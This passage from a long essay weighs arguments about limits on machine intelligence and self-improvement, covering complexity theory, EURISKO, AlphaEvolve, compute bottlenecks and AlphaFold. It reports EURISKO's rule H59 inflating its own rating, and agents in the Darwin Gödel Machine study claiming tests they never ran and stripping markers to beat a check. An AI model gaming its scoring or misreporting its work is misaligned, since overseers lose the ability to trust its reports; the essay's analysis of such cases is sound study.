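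The theorem counters the claim that heuristics would let a machine solve everything. But it doesn't help Geist explain why machines should stop near the human level, because it applies to people too. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who writes that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every hard problem quickly. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

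Complexity would limit intelligence to near the human level only if people already performed close to the best that mathematics allows. Games suggest that they don't. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", while naming chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI. Gwern replies that those games are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant. If a Go board can be any size, working out who can win from a given position is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Programs still play far better than people, although they don't play perfectly either.

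Sceptics could still argue that a much better problem-solver would gain little if it could handle only slightly larger problems. Gwern also doubts this, because small advantages add up in competition. A player with a 94% chance of winning each game has a 99.8% chance of winning the majority of five. A delivery company that cut the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes would have a large advantage over its rivals, because profits in that business are only a few per cent of revenue. These examples show that a small advantage can matter a great deal, but not that it always does, since a slightly better weather forecast may change nobody's plans.

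The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. In a model that Gwern discusses, a team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. The machine can do twice as much work as the team, so its successor has an intelligence of about 2.8. The one after that reaches about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4.

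Self-improvement in this model stops at four times the ability of the whole team that started it, so there is no runaway. But Gwern argues that self-improvement matters if it stops anywhere well above the human level. The model also holds computing power fixed, though a capable machine could earn or otherwise obtain more. Naam's assumption about difficulty and his scale for measuring intelligence are both guesses, so the figure of four shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

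### What superintelligent computers can't do

Geist has continued to write about limits on AI at RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists a 2025 paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, whose subtitle describes it as a preliminary framework for identifying "fundamental limits" on artificial general intelligence. In 2015, Geist presented technical limits as a reason why superintelligence was a practical impossibility. In the 2025 paper's title, they are limits on what a superintelligence could do if one existed.

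This claim is more modest, and complexity theory supports it much better. A theorem about a problem applies to every machine that tries to solve it, however intelligent, but it doesn't rule out a machine far more intelligent than a person. Bostrom could accept the new claim without changing his definition.

Geist's colleagues Vermeer and Heitzenrater have already used the idea. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they build on "prior RAND work" about such limits and hope to base defences against a superintelligence on computational complexity, information theory and physics. Geist also co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which is for people preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Neither paper proves that Geist now expects superintelligence, since a writer can grant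 it for the sake of argument, but preparing for very powerful AI is a long way from his position in 2015.

### Faster methods for old problems

Complexity theorists have a strict standard for calling something impossible. They must define the problem and the operations a machine may use, then prove that every possible method needs at least a certain number of those operations. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote an essay claiming to show that an intelligence explosion was impossible, and Aaronson complained that it didn't "even reach the same galaxy as that standard". Geist's article doesn't meet the standard either, because no theorem shows that the difficulty of a query limits intelligence as a whole.

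In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this kind about a famous problem, multiplying large matrices (square tables of numbers). For n-by-n matrices, the ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, so the work grows as n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to the four quarters of a large matrix, then to the quarters of those quarters and so on, reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to 2.376 by 1990, but only to 2.371 over the next 34 years.

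In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had given an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A 111-page paper followed on 24 November. It gives the exponent as exactly 9/4, adding a lower bound, an argument that no general method can have a smaller exponent. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the paper's result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that a computer can multiply matrices almost as fast as it can write down their entries. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

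For matrices with a million rows and columns, and leaving out constant factors, the different exponents give:

| Exponent | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| 3 (the ordinary method) | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2.371 (the record in 2024) | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 2.25 (OpenAI's method) | 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 2 (the old conjecture) | 10<sup>12</sup> |

Constant factors matter in practice. Strassen's method is useful for large matrices, but the later algorithms with record-low exponents have constants so large that nobody uses them. A lower exponent therefore doesn't by itself make any real computation faster.

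The lower bound applies to a superintelligence as much as to any other machine, but it is a mild limit. At this size, an exponent of 2.25 takes about 32 times as many operations as the conjecture would have allowed, which is far smaller than the gap between a polynomial and an exponential. The faster method, which a machine found, bears more directly on Geist's argument. It showed that the exponent could go well below 2.371, although three decades with hardly any progress could easily have suggested that 2.371 was close to the limit.

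The second result concerns linear programming, which businesses use to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and one of its corners is the best plan. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed shapes in n dimensions on which Dantzig's version visits all 2<sup>n</sup> corners. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method that is never exponentially slow, although the number of steps depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

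Theorists wanted a strongly polynomial method, one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. OpenAI released an AI-generated one on 24 November 2026, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which holds that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of such a shape. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the theory of optimisation, calls these the two big open problems in the field. The disproof also sets a limit on the simplex method. If every route between two corners is very long, a program that must walk along the edges from one to the other will be slow, whichever edges it chooses.

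Both results contradict Geist's assumption that a machine has little to gain from better algorithms. Experts had studied linear programming and matrix multiplication for more than fifty years, and there were still better general methods to find. Neither result gets around exponential growth, because both problems already had polynomial methods.

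## Programs that improve themselves

Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so an AI system that found a faster way to multiply matrices could help speed up its own successors. Good's intelligence explosion would require a long series of such improvements, in which each generation of machines designs the next. Newell and Simon had something like this in mind when they tried to make GPS improve itself. Geist draws most of his evidence on self-improvement from a later program, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford before he turned to Cyc.

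### Why AM worked and then stopped

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Lenat built in 1976 to make discoveries in mathematics. AM started with about 100 simple concepts and 243 heuristics for exploring them. A short piece of code in the programming language Lisp defined each concept. The code for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could change "set" to "list" to define a more general concept. It then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them.

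One of AM's heuristics defined the overlap between two concepts as a new concept when some, but not all, examples of one were also examples of the other. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how this led to prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations are pairs, collected them, and identified the numbers that factored in this way. Next it tried adding only primes and found that the sums were the even numbers. It had arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

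After this promising start, AM ran out of interesting discoveries. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. They also stress that its early success owed much to how it represented concepts. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them seldom made sense. Lenat (1983) wrote in *EURISKO* that, looking back, it seemed "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

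Some of the meaning in AM's discoveries also came from Lenat. AM turned every list into a list of the same length that contained only the letter T. Lenat saw that these lists could stand for numbers and named them accordingly. Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM, found that the heuristic behind this step could work only once, because it couldn't operate on the kind of concept it had just produced.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them thoroughly. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not done the follow-up experiments that would have shown why it succeeded and why it stopped.

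### Rules that revise other rules

If AM stopped for lack of new heuristics, a program that could discover heuristics might keep going. Lenat designed EURISKO to do this, but for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, each a block of code averaging about 60 lines. Almost any change to a block broke it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of labelled parts, such as a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, a slower test to confirm this, and a list of new concepts to define. The average piece of code shrank to about three lines, and changes began to produce useful rules.

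EURISKO treated its rules, called heuristics, as concepts like any others, so they could operate on each other. In an example from Lenat, a general rule recommended trying to generalise anything that had often succeeded, which included a rule called H12. Another rule loosened H12's quick test for relevance by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version passed this test much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, followed each only some of the time, and recorded the results. One rule it kept forbade changing "and" to "or" in a rule's conditions.

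EURISKO thus learned, in a small way, how to learn. In about 500 hours of computing on mathematics, it produced a thousand candidate concepts. Of these, 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of label for the parts of a concept. None of the heuristics was a powerful new rule for mathematics itself. Lenat thought this might be because people had already explored elementary mathematics so thoroughly.

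### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for playing a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, and the designer had to choose about 50 features for each one, such as its armour, agility and weapons. If each feature had ten possible values, a single ship could take 10<sup>50</sup> forms.

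Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and gave EURISKO a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the fleet, at first randomly, and fought the new version against the old one in simulation. It then looked for differences between the two that might explain the result. If it found several possible explanations, it designed more fleets to test which was right, and it turned the lessons into heuristics that guided later changes. For example, enough armour made a ship invulnerable to energy guns in the simulations, so EURISKO lowered its rating of these guns from 500 to 100 on a scale of 1,000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares the process to natural selection.

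Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 big ships with one huge gun each, close to the design the game's makers had calculated to be the best. Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After the fourth, the opponent had 1 ship and EURISKO had 46, and the fifth eliminated the opponent.

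Many of the program's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. The program also found by accident that opponents could not hit a tiny, very agile ship, when a lifeboat survived round after round of a lost battle. Such a ship guaranteed at least a draw, because it could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs.

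The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of these tricks useless. EURISKO won again with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held, including one that favoured nearly extreme solutions, so it could use what it had learned in the first year to design a good ship quickly in the second.

Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so a player with an even chance in every battle would win both tournaments only once in 4,096 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but EURISKO's share of the success is much harder to determine. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of running time. He removed heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the ratings of those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that "neither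 party could have won alone".

This split is Lenat's own guess, and others had no easy way to check it. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, notes that he never released EURISKO's source code. It proposes testing whether well-known methods could also have won the tournament. If each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, EURISKO had time for thousands of them, and an ordinary search through that many fleets might have found the same loopholes. A later thread, *Found*, reports that AM's code, and possibly EURISKO's, has turned up in public archives.

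### How EURISKO damaged itself

Some of EURISKO's changes to itself were harmful. One of its first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Any safeguard he wrote was code that the rules could change, so he eventually had to put a small part of the program where EURISKO couldn't modify it.

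Another new heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should delete them. EURISKO had written this heuristic too, and luckily it was among the first to be deleted. Lenat had also let the program edit the code for choosing its next task, and these edits "always resulted in bugs".

EURISKO had a little more success at speeding up its own code. Lisp has a slow test for whether two things have the same contents, and a fast one for whether they are the same object in the computer's memory. EURISKO replaced some of the slow tests with fast ones, following a rule for replacing a slow operation with a faster one that could often do the same job. Most of the replacements introduced errors, because Lenat usually had a good reason for choosing the slow test, but a few were real improvements. He concluded that random changes to a large program are far more likely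 to break it than to improve it.

### Geist's two lessons

Geist concludes that a program like EURISKO needs human judgement. EURISKO could invent new ideas, but most of them were stupid, and it could identify those only by testing them exhaustively in simulated games.

Lenat agreed that EURISKO lacked something, but he thought this could change. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum report that AM and EURISKO were ultimately limited by how little they knew, rather than by the number of methods or computing time. The programs were like a campfire that dies out because it is too far from the trees to set them alight. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat wrote that even the largest learning programs knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

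This diagnosis suggests a very different future from the one Geist expects. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that the more knowledge a machine had, the faster it would make discoveries, so its learning would speed up once it had enough. They wrote that no one would find out whether its rate of discovery would keep rising or start to fall until it had passed the limits of human knowledge.

Geist's second lesson is that a machine that redefines its concepts may change its goals, because its goals are made of those concepts. EURISKO could create, change and delete concepts, and Geist expects any human-level machine to do the same, since better concepts make hard problems much easier. He argues that undecidability makes it mathematically impossible to guarantee that translating a goal into new concepts preserves its meaning. So he expects goals to change rapidly, probably towards survival and reproduction.

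Undecidability supports this less than Geist suggests. No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing, but people can still prove it for particular pairs. Engineers already use CompCert, a compiler that translates programs from one language into another and comes with a computer-checked proof that it preserves their behaviour. A cautious machine could limit itself to changes it can verify. Geist's worry is stronger for a goal such as keeping people safe, because nobody has defined that goal exactly enough to prove that a new version of it means the same thing.

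This second lesson is also a better argument against Bostrom's plans for controlling a superintelligence than against superintelligence itself. A machine doesn't become less intelligent when its goals change. The risk of such a change would limit its intelligence only if it noticed the risk and held back from improving itself, and a machine that didn't care whether its goals changed would have no reason to hold back.

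### Walsh's distinction and his series

Walsh objects more generally that people who expect a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. By 2016, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but a program that recognised speech better was no better at designing neural networks. People had made all the improvements to deep learning, and with difficulty. Walsh thinks people are much the same, since they find it far easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning.

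Even a machine that can improve itself might not get far. In Walsh's series of redesigns, each gain is half the one before, and the machine never quite doubles its starting ability. To see why, call the sum of all the gains S:

S = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

If S = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, doubling every term gives 2S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 1 + S, so S is 1, the same as the starting ability.

The result depends on each gain being half the previous one. If each gain is instead a fraction r of the one before, the machine's ability approaches 1 + 0.5/(1 − r), which rises steeply as r nears 1.

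| Each gain as a share of the previous one | Limit, as a multiple of the starting ability |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 99% | 51 |
| 100% | None |

Diminishing returns don't always imply a limit. Suppose successive redesigns add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on of the machine's starting ability. Each gain is smaller than the last, yet their sum grows without limit. The machine passes double its starting ability after three redesigns and triple after ten, but needs more than 12,000 to reach ten times. In practice, progress would be very slow unless the redesigns also came faster and faster.

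Walsh offers the series only as an illustration and gives no evidence that the right fraction is a half. Whether self-improvement would level off like this depends on how a machine's growing skill at research compares with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Bostrom makes the same comparison in his equation for the growth of intelligence.

### AI systems that do AI research

Walsh's distinction fits speech recognition better than it fits programming. AI systems are themselves programs, so a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at part of the work of improving AI.

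AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much as EURISKO did in Traveller. A user supplies a program to improve and a way to score it automatically. Gemini language models generate changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then includes some of the best ones in the models' next prompts. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Strassen's method needs 49. It also produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

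AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the models it runs on. It made one important piece of the training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This is the feedback loop in Good's argument, but the gain was small. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, and DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2025 that a round took months.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with EURISKO supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's diagnosis. EURISKO's changes to its own code were mostly harmful because it had so little knowledge of programming built in, whereas AlphaEvolve's Gemini models were trained on a vast amount of code written by people. But people still have to choose the problem and the scoring method for AlphaEvolve. Since it can't change how it is scored, it can't cheat as easily as H59 did.

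*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a program more freedom to change itself. The program began as a simple coding agent, a language model with a few tools for editing files and running commands. It could rewrite its own code, but not the underlying model. After 80 rounds, its score on a test of real software repairs had risen from 20% to 50%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, rather than the improved agents. The score still rose, but by less, so the agents had become better at repairing software and also at improving agents. Walsh doubted that this second ability would follow from being good at a task.

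The same experiment also produced a modern counterpart to H59. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, so the researchers added a check that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent then got a perfect score on the check by removing the markers, without solving the problem. This supports Geist's point that self-modifying programs need supervision.

Besides writing code, an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried them out so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the result. The study also recruited 24 human experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing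 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts.

The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That trend implies that they were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts in December and matched them around July. Eight tasks are a small sample, and questions that take a laboratory months may require a different kind of judgement. But the result makes it hard to argue that machines can only carry out research that people have planned.

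Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A speedup might be expected if AI systems are this good at research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

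AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the other 70%, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean, would take as long as before, so the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors. According to the headline in The News International, he credited it with faster Gemini releases.

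Both accounts can be true. If improvements become harder to find over time, AI's help may be what keeps progress steady. A company can also release models more often while each one improves by less. Still, DeepMind's October figures are better evidence about acceleration than a remark in an interview, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people could still misjudge their effect.

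### The bottleneck in computing

Lenat and Feigenbaum described the main obstacle to faster research long before AI could do research. They wrote that a million people looking for a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments to do next. AI research has a similar problem. A laboratory could run a million copies of an AI researcher, but they would have to share the same chips both to run and to do their experiments. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, as the example of the transformer and the LSTM showed.

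How much this matters depends on how well extra research work can make up for a shortage of computing. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with the formula

P = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where P is the pace of research, L is the amount of research work that people and AI do, and C is the computing available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when ρ is 0 the formula becomes P = √(LC). The table shows what happens if the amount of research work grows and computing stays the same.

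| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the research work | Pace with unlimited research work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

If ρ is −1, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double the pace of research, but if it is −0.2, they could do 32 years of research in one year. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two replaced each other easily. In another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, extra researchers achieved little without extra computing. With data from only four companies, Whitfill and Wu could not tell which version was right.

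AI could loosen the bottleneck. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, an effect *TasteVal* measured. If a model uses computing 2.3 times as efficiently, a laboratory gains about as much as it would from 2.3 times the computing, and every limit in the table rises by the same factor. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Some improvements need no large experiment, since an engineer can time a faster piece of code in seconds, as AlphaEvolve's automatic scoring does.

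These gains have limits too. A laboratory that chose its experiments perfectly would still have to run some, and efficiency can't keep doubling every three months once most of the waste is gone. More efficient algorithms also reduce the need for computing less if researchers use the computing they save to run bigger experiments, as they usually have. Kaplan, whose company has seen large gains from better algorithms, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

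A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent the sudden explosion, over minutes, hours or days, that Bostrom describes. It would be much weaker support for Geist's claim that superintelligence is impossible, because it limits the speed of research but not what research can eventually achieve. Even if AI systems doing the research only doubled its pace, a laboratory would make ten years of progress in five.

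## Whether thinking can replace experiments

Experiments on AI systems need chips, but in biology or engineering, researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and for somebody to build the equipment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both suggested that a superintelligence could skip much of this by thinking. Bostrom writes that a sufficiently superior mind "might be able to learn much by simply introspecting" on how it works.

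Yudkowsky makes the claim most fully in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker in code, one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture of a universe with different physics. A second picture comes ten years later. By studying each picture for a decade, people work out much of that universe's physics, and they eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent the message.

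Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a webcam frame contains far more than 20 bits.

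But the bits have to be relevant to the question, as Yudkowsky himself notes, and those in the frames of a falling apple barely are. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is about a nanometre, far too small for a webcam whose pixels might each cover a millimetre. The frames might lead a superintelligence to think of the theory, but they couldn't show that it was true. A participant in the forum discussion *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* adds that Newton's law can be written with far fewer symbols, so a mind that prefers simple explanations would choose it. Physicists had better evidence against Newton's law from decades of measurements of Mercury's orbit.

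Even the people in the story need new data. They have to make major changes to their theory after seeing the third picture, and they later learn a lot from reading the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments.

### Thinkism

In the 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the title as a mocking name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly expects machines to become smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045. But if such a machine appeared on a particular day in 2045, he says, "not much" would happen the next day.

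Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how the body ages just by thinking about all the existing research, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Seven years later, Geist made much the same objection about the "tedium" of repeated trial and error.

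A superintelligence could experiment on a simulation instead. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that checking whether the omission matters takes as long as the real process. He accepts that simulations can help scientists choose the most promising experiments.

Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013) by arguing that people often fail to draw conclusions from what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody used one to discover cells until the seventeenth century. A cleverer mind might have worked out both much sooner.

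Anissimov also cites an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants had seen Napoleon's face before and only had to pick him out from the faces they knew. If someone knows 5,000 faces, that takes about 12 bits. The experiment shows how little new data a mind needs if it already knows a lot, but not that it could have done without the earlier data.

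Anissimov is more persuasive about experiments themselves. A superintelligence could run them faster, run many at once, make them smaller and choose better ones. In 2013, a robotic system could already test 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He thinks a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

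A simple formula separates the two positions. Suppose a project takes n rounds, and each round needs d weeks of thinking and e weeks of laboratory work. The total time is

T = n(d + e).

If a project needs 20 rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and three weeks in the laboratory, it takes 140 weeks. A machine that thought instantly would finish in 60 weeks. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds, it would finish in 15 weeks. If automation then cut the laboratory time to one week per round, it would finish in five weeks.

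Kelly is right that the total can't be shorter than one necessary experiment. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, more thinking or parallel testing won't produce its result sooner. But Anissimov is right that most research takes much longer than this minimum. He goes too far when he suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds, since that is true only of d.

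### Protein folding

Kelly and Geist both attacked the same scenario, in which a superintelligence solves the protein folding problem and then quickly builds advanced nanotechnology. AI has since largely solved the protein folding problem.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that some proteins refold by themselves after a chemical has unfolded them, so the order of the amino acids must determine the shape. The problem was to predict the shape from the order.

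Finding a protein's shape by trying every possibility would take far too long. If each link of a 100-link chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10<sup>27</sup> years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. This is another combinatorial explosion that a good method can avoid.

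Researchers could also try to calculate a protein's shape from physics by simulating how every atom moves. In 2011 a team at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins folding, but the proteins were small and folded unusually fast. This method comes closest to working out the shape by thought, although its designers had adjusted the forces in the simulation to match experiments.

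Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, instead learned from known protein structures. It first searches for related proteins in other species. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which is a clue that they are close in space.

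The program keeps one table of the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. It passes both through 48 blocks of a neural network, which use each table to improve the other. The blocks also check the pairs for consistency, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Another part of the network then uses the second table to calculate each amino acid's position in space. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

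The field already had a fair test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have just found but not yet published, and teams try to predict them. The main score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a bit less than the width of an atom.)

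In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with experimental results. On the hardest proteins it scored 87. The first AlphaFold had scored just under 60 on these two years earlier, and the best programs before that had scored about 40.

### What each side can claim

AlphaFold 2 is awkward for Geist's argument. He had used protein folding as an example of fanciful thinking, and five years later a program that nobody would call superintelligent could predict most protein structures from their amino acid sequences. It has replaced much laboratory work. Experiments had determined the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and in 2021 AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures.

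Andrei Lupas's group at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen spent about ten years trying to interpret X-ray data from one protein. It then solved the structure in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction. The X-ray data still mattered, but the group had been missing the thinking needed to interpret them.

Geist and Kelly can point out that AlphaFold relied on thousands of experimenters, who had already done the hard work that Geist thought genius couldn't replace. John Kendrew published the first protein structure in 1958, and in 1971 researchers set up a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with seven structures. By 2020 it had about 170,000, which DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2. The archive's American managers have put the average cost of determining a structure at about $100,000, or $17 billion for the whole collection. The program also needed huge databases of protein sequences,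 which came from laboratories too.

The experiments AlphaFold relied on had to happen only once, and any future machine could start from their results. So although AlphaFold is good evidence against Bostrom's idea of deducing the world from a few elementary facts, it is much weaker evidence against rapid progress by a machine that can use everything scientists have published.

How much further such a machine could get by thinking depends on the field. Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, which holds precise answers in a standard format. *Mutating every DNA letter of a genome shows surprising effects* (Nature, September 2026) reported that top AI models had failed to predict what happened when researchers changed a virus's entire DNA code. A model that can predict a protein's shape may still be poor at predicting how a change to that protein affects a living thing.

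Even for structures, prediction hasn't made experiments unnecessary. In a 2023 paper, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that some of its highest-confidence predictions were wrong in important details. They concluded that the predictions "accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination". AlphaFold also predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it or everything the protein does afterward.

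The second part of Bostrom's scenario has not come true. Biologists have made many useful new proteins, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing them, alongside Jumper and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. But predicting structures did not lead quickly to advanced nanotechnology, which shows that solving protein folding was a much smaller part of the job than the scenario suggests. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he was describing what a superintelligence could do, and nobody has built one.

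### AI systems in the laboratory

Since AlphaFold, AI systems have started to take on other parts of laboratory research. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain parasitic pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. After two days, its top suggestion was that the pieces of DNA use tails from different viruses. His team had reached the same answer after about ten years of work, but hadn't published it.

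This comparison overstates the system's achievement. The system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had already described part of the answer, and the team had spent most of the ten years on experiments as well as ideas. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, although he would still have had to test it.

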